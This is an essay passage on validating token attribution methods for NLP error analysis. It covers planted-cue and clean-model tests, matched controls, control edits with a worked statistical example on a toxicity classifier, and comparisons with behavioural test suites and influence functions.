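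*Local Additive Feature Attribution* provides a good checklist of choices to settle in advance. It includes the output being explained, the unit that receives a score, the baseline, how the method represents missing features, the number of steps or samples, and any rescaling before display. The analyst should complete it before computing any profiles for the real errors, because a checklist completed afterwards does not show how many other versions of the analysis the analyst tried.

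### Testing the method where the answer is known

The analyst trains a model of the same architecture on data with a planted cue that produces the suspected kind of fault, following the protocol of Bastings and colleagues, and checks whether the attribution method finds the cue. Bastings and colleagues used invented tokens as cues, but they mention that existing words would also work if the data contained no counterexamples to the planted rule.

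For identity terms, the test would be more realistic if the planted word also appeared in some non-toxic examples. A real identity term probably raises the score for "toxic" without deciding the label, so the analyst could plant a word so that 80% of the training examples containing it are labeled toxic. The model would then rely on the word more in some texts than in others. To find the texts in which the attribution method should rank the word highly, the analyst has to replace it in each test text and measure how much the output changes.

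If the method fails this test, the analyst can try another method or other settings, but only before anyone looks at the real errors.

An analyst should also check for false alarms, because a method could pass the planted-fault test by highlighting unusual words in any model. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent. Testing this requires a clean model, one that does not rely on the cue. Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test on images, and the attribution maps often highlighted a hospital tag that the clean model did not rely on.

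For text, the analyst should first confirm with edits that the cue barely changes the clean model's scores, not just its labels. The analyst should then compute the same profiles for the clean model as for the faulty one. Randomizing the model's weights, one of the sanity checks the checklist accepts, can't replace this test, because a method's attributions can change with the weights and still highlight cues that a trained model ignores.

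The false alarm rate determines how much a highlighted word should change the analyst's mind. Suppose the method puts a cue in the top three tokens in 90% of texts when the model relies on it and in 30% when it does not. If the analyst initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model relied on the cue, one highlight should raise this to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

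With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would be 0.67. If sixty comments are highlighted, each of the other 59 adds less evidence than the first, because a method that wrongly highlights a word in one text will probably do so in others.

The analyst should train the planted and clean models several times, each with a different seed (the number that starts a computer's random choices). Bastings and colleagues did not do this. If the attribution method itself samples at random, as LIME does, the analyst should also run it on the failing model with several seeds. But the analyst should not retrain the failing model, since that could change its errors.

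The analyst should compare the attributions with those from a second method that is not closely related to the first, since similar methods may agree because they share a weakness. When the two disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measuring each method's approximation error using more computation. The analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

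The analyst still has to decide in advance how to handle conflicting attribution profiles. A cautious rule is to treat them as no evidence either way and rely on the edits.

### Comparing errors with correct outputs

An analyst should first check that the model's apparent errors are real. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) examined a dataset for identifying relationships in text, such as whether a person works for a company. Trained annotators rechecked examples that at least half of 49 models had got wrong. In the test set, they revised 49.9% of these labels, compared with 8.9% in a control group that most models had classified correctly. After the revision, the models' average F1 score rose from 62.1% to 70.1%. An analyst using the original labels would have tried to explain many "errors" that were correct outputs.

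**Use matched correct cases.** *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that analysts can mistake a feature for the cause of failure when it is just as common in successful cases. Wu and colleagues give an example involving BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Several experts suspected that distractors confused it, for instance when a question asked for a person and the passage named several people. The researchers found 192 errors that fitted this description, or 5.7% of all errors. But the correct answers gave a different picture:

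| Group of questions | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is an entity, such as a person or date | 80% |
| The passage also contains another entity of that type | 79% |
| The model also chose an entity of the right type | 88% |

Distractors barely changed BiDAF's accuracy, and experts who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after creating similar groups.

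The analyst needs to compare the heatmap for each error with the heatmap for a correct case that contains the same cue and has a similar length. Both heatmaps must explain the same output. For a toxicity classifier, this is the logit for "toxic", both in the false positives and in the harmless comments it classified correctly. If the analyst explained the predicted label each time, the heatmaps could differ simply because the labels do.

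A cue can cause errors even if it is highlighted equally often in errors and correct outputs. For example, an identity term might raise every comment's score by the same amount, and so be highlighted about equally often in both groups, but cause errors only in comments that were already close to the threshold. Comparing the groups can show that the heatmaps do not distinguish errors from correct outputs, but testing whether the term causes the errors requires editing the input.

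**Blind labeling can test how readers interpret heatmaps.** Leavitt and Morcos compare the visual inspection of model explanations to a Rorschach test, because it can reinforce what the researcher already believes. To prevent this, the analyst can mix the heatmaps of errors and correct cases, hide the predictions, and ask readers whether each heatmap shows the model relying on the suspected cue. Some heatmaps should have randomly shuffled scores. If readers find a convincing cause in these as often as in the real ones, their explanations don't depend on the attributions.

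Having two readers, as in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, is not enough, because readers who expect the same cause may agree on it even when it is wrong.

### Confirming the cause with edits

A hypothesis based on a set of errors will partly fit chance features of those errors, so the analyst should test it on other errors. The simplest way is to split the errors at random before the analysis, look for causes in one half, and use edits to test those causes in the other half. Alt and colleagues went further and tested their hypotheses on four models they had not used to select the difficult examples.

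Wu and colleagues tested the distractor hypothesis by replacing the wrong answer in the passage with the symbol "#" in all 192 errors. BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 91 cases and a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it still selected the same place, which now contained "#". The researchers conclude that distractors confuse the model in many of these errors, even though distractors do not make it less accurate overall.

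This test has no control edit. Removing the chosen answer forces the model to choose another, and the correct answer may have been its second choice. In some errors, the wrong answer scores only slightly above the correct one, so almost any edit would correct them.

*EDIT* (2026) shows how much a control can matter. It concerns language models that grade students' answers, and it tries to find the step in a model's written reasoning that led to a wrong mark. The researchers had another model rewrite the selected step, generated four continuations, and counted a success if any of them reached the correct mark. They did the same with random steps from similar positions in the reasoning:

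| Dataset | Selected step | Random step |
|---|---|---|
| Biology answers | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| History answers | 22.0% | 16.6% |

Rewriting the step that the method selected succeeded for 33.5% of the biology errors, but rewriting a random step worked nearly as often, so the selection added only 3.5 points. Without this control, it would seem that the method had found the cause of a third of the errors.

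For token attributions, the control is to replace a random word in the same text that matches the suspected word in part of speech, frequency and rough position. Another option is an edit that should make no difference. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests language models that review scientific papers. It compares edits that damage a paper's reasoning with neutral ones, such as changing American spelling to British.

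The edited text also has to sound natural and keep its correct label. If replacing an identity term turns a harmless comment into an insult, a prediction of "toxic" is no longer an error. In the study of automatic reviewers, one of the researchers read ten neutral edits of each type to check that the meaning had not changed. Software can help write the edits. *Polyjuice* (2021) describes a version of GPT-2 that is trained to produce realistic variations of a sentence and lets the user control what changes and where.

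Removing a cue tests only whether existing errors depend on it. To test whether the cue can produce errors, the analyst should also add it to correctly classified texts and count the new errors.

### An invented example

Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 100 harmless comments, each containing an identity term. An attribution method ranks the term among the top three tokens in 60 of them. Replacing the term with a neutral noun corrects 18 of the errors. An analyst who stopped here might report that the classifier relies too heavily on identity terms and illustrate this with a few of the 60 heatmaps.

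Two controls change the conclusion. In the first, the analyst matches each false positive with a harmless comment that also contains an identity term but that the classifier labelled correctly. The identity term is among the top three tokens by attribution in 55 of these matched comments. In the second, the analyst replaces a matched random word in each false positive, which corrects 15 of them.

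If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two proportions, each based on 100 cases, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

| Comparison | Rates | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the top three: errors and correct cases | 60% and 55% | 5 points | 7.0 points |
| Errors corrected: identity term and random word | 18% and 15% | 3 points | 5.2 points |

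Both differences are smaller than their standard errors, so chance could easily have produced them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the edits runs from about −7 to +13 points, which excludes the difference of at least 15 points that the analyst predicted in writing.

The data need a paired test because each error has its own matched case and both edits use the same 100 errors, so the samples are not independent. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different results, which here are the errors that one edit corrected and the other did not. If both edits corrected the same ten errors, then eight were corrected only by replacing the identity term and five only by replacing the random word. If the two edits were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time.

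The overlap could be different, but the result would not be significant whatever the overlap was. In the most favourable case, all 15 errors corrected by the random edit are among the 18, which leaves a split of three to zero and a p-value of 0.25. For the heatmaps, the most favourable pairing gives a p-value of 0.06.

The heatmaps therefore did not support the suspected cause, though identity terms may still have a small effect. To detect a true difference of three points with 80% probability, the analyst would need about 2,400 errors for each edit, again treating the samples as independent.

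The same data allow a more direct test of the attributions. If a high score means that the term caused the error, the edit should correct a larger share of the 60 highlighted comments than of the other 40. Suppose it corrects 11 of the 60 (18%) and 7 of the 40 (18%). Then the highlighting does not help predict which errors the edit will correct. If it had corrected 17 of the 60 and 1 of the 40, the scores would have been informative, even though the total was the same.

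### What attributions have to beat

An analyst who finds a real cause with attributions might have found it without them. To test this, two analysts or groups could study the same errors for the same amount of time, with only one using heatmaps. They would then be compared by how many of their proposed causes hold up under controlled edits on new data. Attributions can be compared with at least three alternatives.

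*Errudite* analyzes errors by comparing error rates across groups of inputs and by rewriting inputs. In the invented example, the analyst could have compared the false positive rate for harmless comments with and without identity terms, and then edited the comments, all without a heatmap.

The main weakness is that the analyst has to think of the groups first. *iSEA* addresses this by offering automatically found groups as initial hypotheses. Language models can now propose error types as well, as in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which evaluates AI agents, collects several independent judgements of each error, takes the most common one and then groups similar error types. This vote makes the labels more consistent, but the resulting categories still need testing, as hypotheses from heatmaps do.

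**Behavioural test suites.** Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. Users go through a list of language abilities, such as handling negation or names, and write tests of three kinds:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple examples with known answers.
- **Invariance tests** make a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in an airline review.
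- **Directional tests** make a change with a predictable effect. For instance, adding "You are lame." should not make a review more positive.

One minimum functionality test used sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In late 2019, the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft and Amazon failed on 100% of these sentences, and Google's failed on 90.4%. A BERT model with 92.7% accuracy on a standard test set failed on 84.8%, while RoBERTa failed on only 7.2%. The test revealed a specific weakness that overall accuracy did not show, and it required no access to the models' internals.

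The CheckList paper also reports the kind of user study that attributions need, comparing practitioners who had the tool with those who did not. Those with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs. Its main limitation is that people find only the faults they think of testing for. It also identifies inputs on which a model fails, but there may still be several possible causes for the failure.

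**Tracing errors to training examples.** Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, ask which training examples led a model to its prediction. Training the model again without each example would be too slow, so they estimate the effect:

$$\text{influence}(z_i) = \nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

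Here $z_i$ is a training example, $\theta$ is the model's learned weights, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a label. $L_{\hat y}$ is the loss for the label the model predicted on the test text, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive influence means removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction, so when the prediction is wrong, the examples with the highest influence may have caused the error.

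Han and colleagues checked the influence estimates for BERT by retraining the model. Removing the most positively influential 10% of training examples lowered its average confidence by 6.0% on film reviews and 11.6% on sentence pairs. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% on the reviews and left it almost unchanged on the pairs.

The training examples that most support a prediction can reveal cues that don't correspond to any single token. In one test item, the model had to decide whether "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". It correctly answered yes. The training examples that most supported this answer included the pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", which share most of their words. This suggests that the model uses word overlap.

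The analyst still has to notice what the training examples have in common. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, influence functions did not lead people to reject faulty image classifiers. The method is also slow, taking about ten minutes per test text on one graphics card with only 10,000 training examples. It also needs access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have for large language models.

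### Where attributions might add something

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* argues that studying behaviour alone is not enough, because different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model may ignore an instruction because it gives the instruction too little weight or because it gives something else too much.

This is a good argument for looking inside a model, but it supports token attributions less than it seems to. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values would give identical scores to two models that produced the same output for every possible input, even if the models worked differently inside. Any advantage these methods have over ordinary behavioural tests would have to be practical, such as finding the right words to edit more quickly.

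Attributions may offer such an advantage for long prompts. Tan and colleagues suggest using heatmaps to choose which parts of a prompt to rewrite. This fits the hypothesis-only view, because running the rewritten prompt tests the idea immediately. The analyst could easily compare heatmaps with alternatives by counting how many rewrites it takes to correct each error when the order comes from the heatmap, is random, or comes from removing one section at a time. The count should include the model runs needed to produce the attributions.
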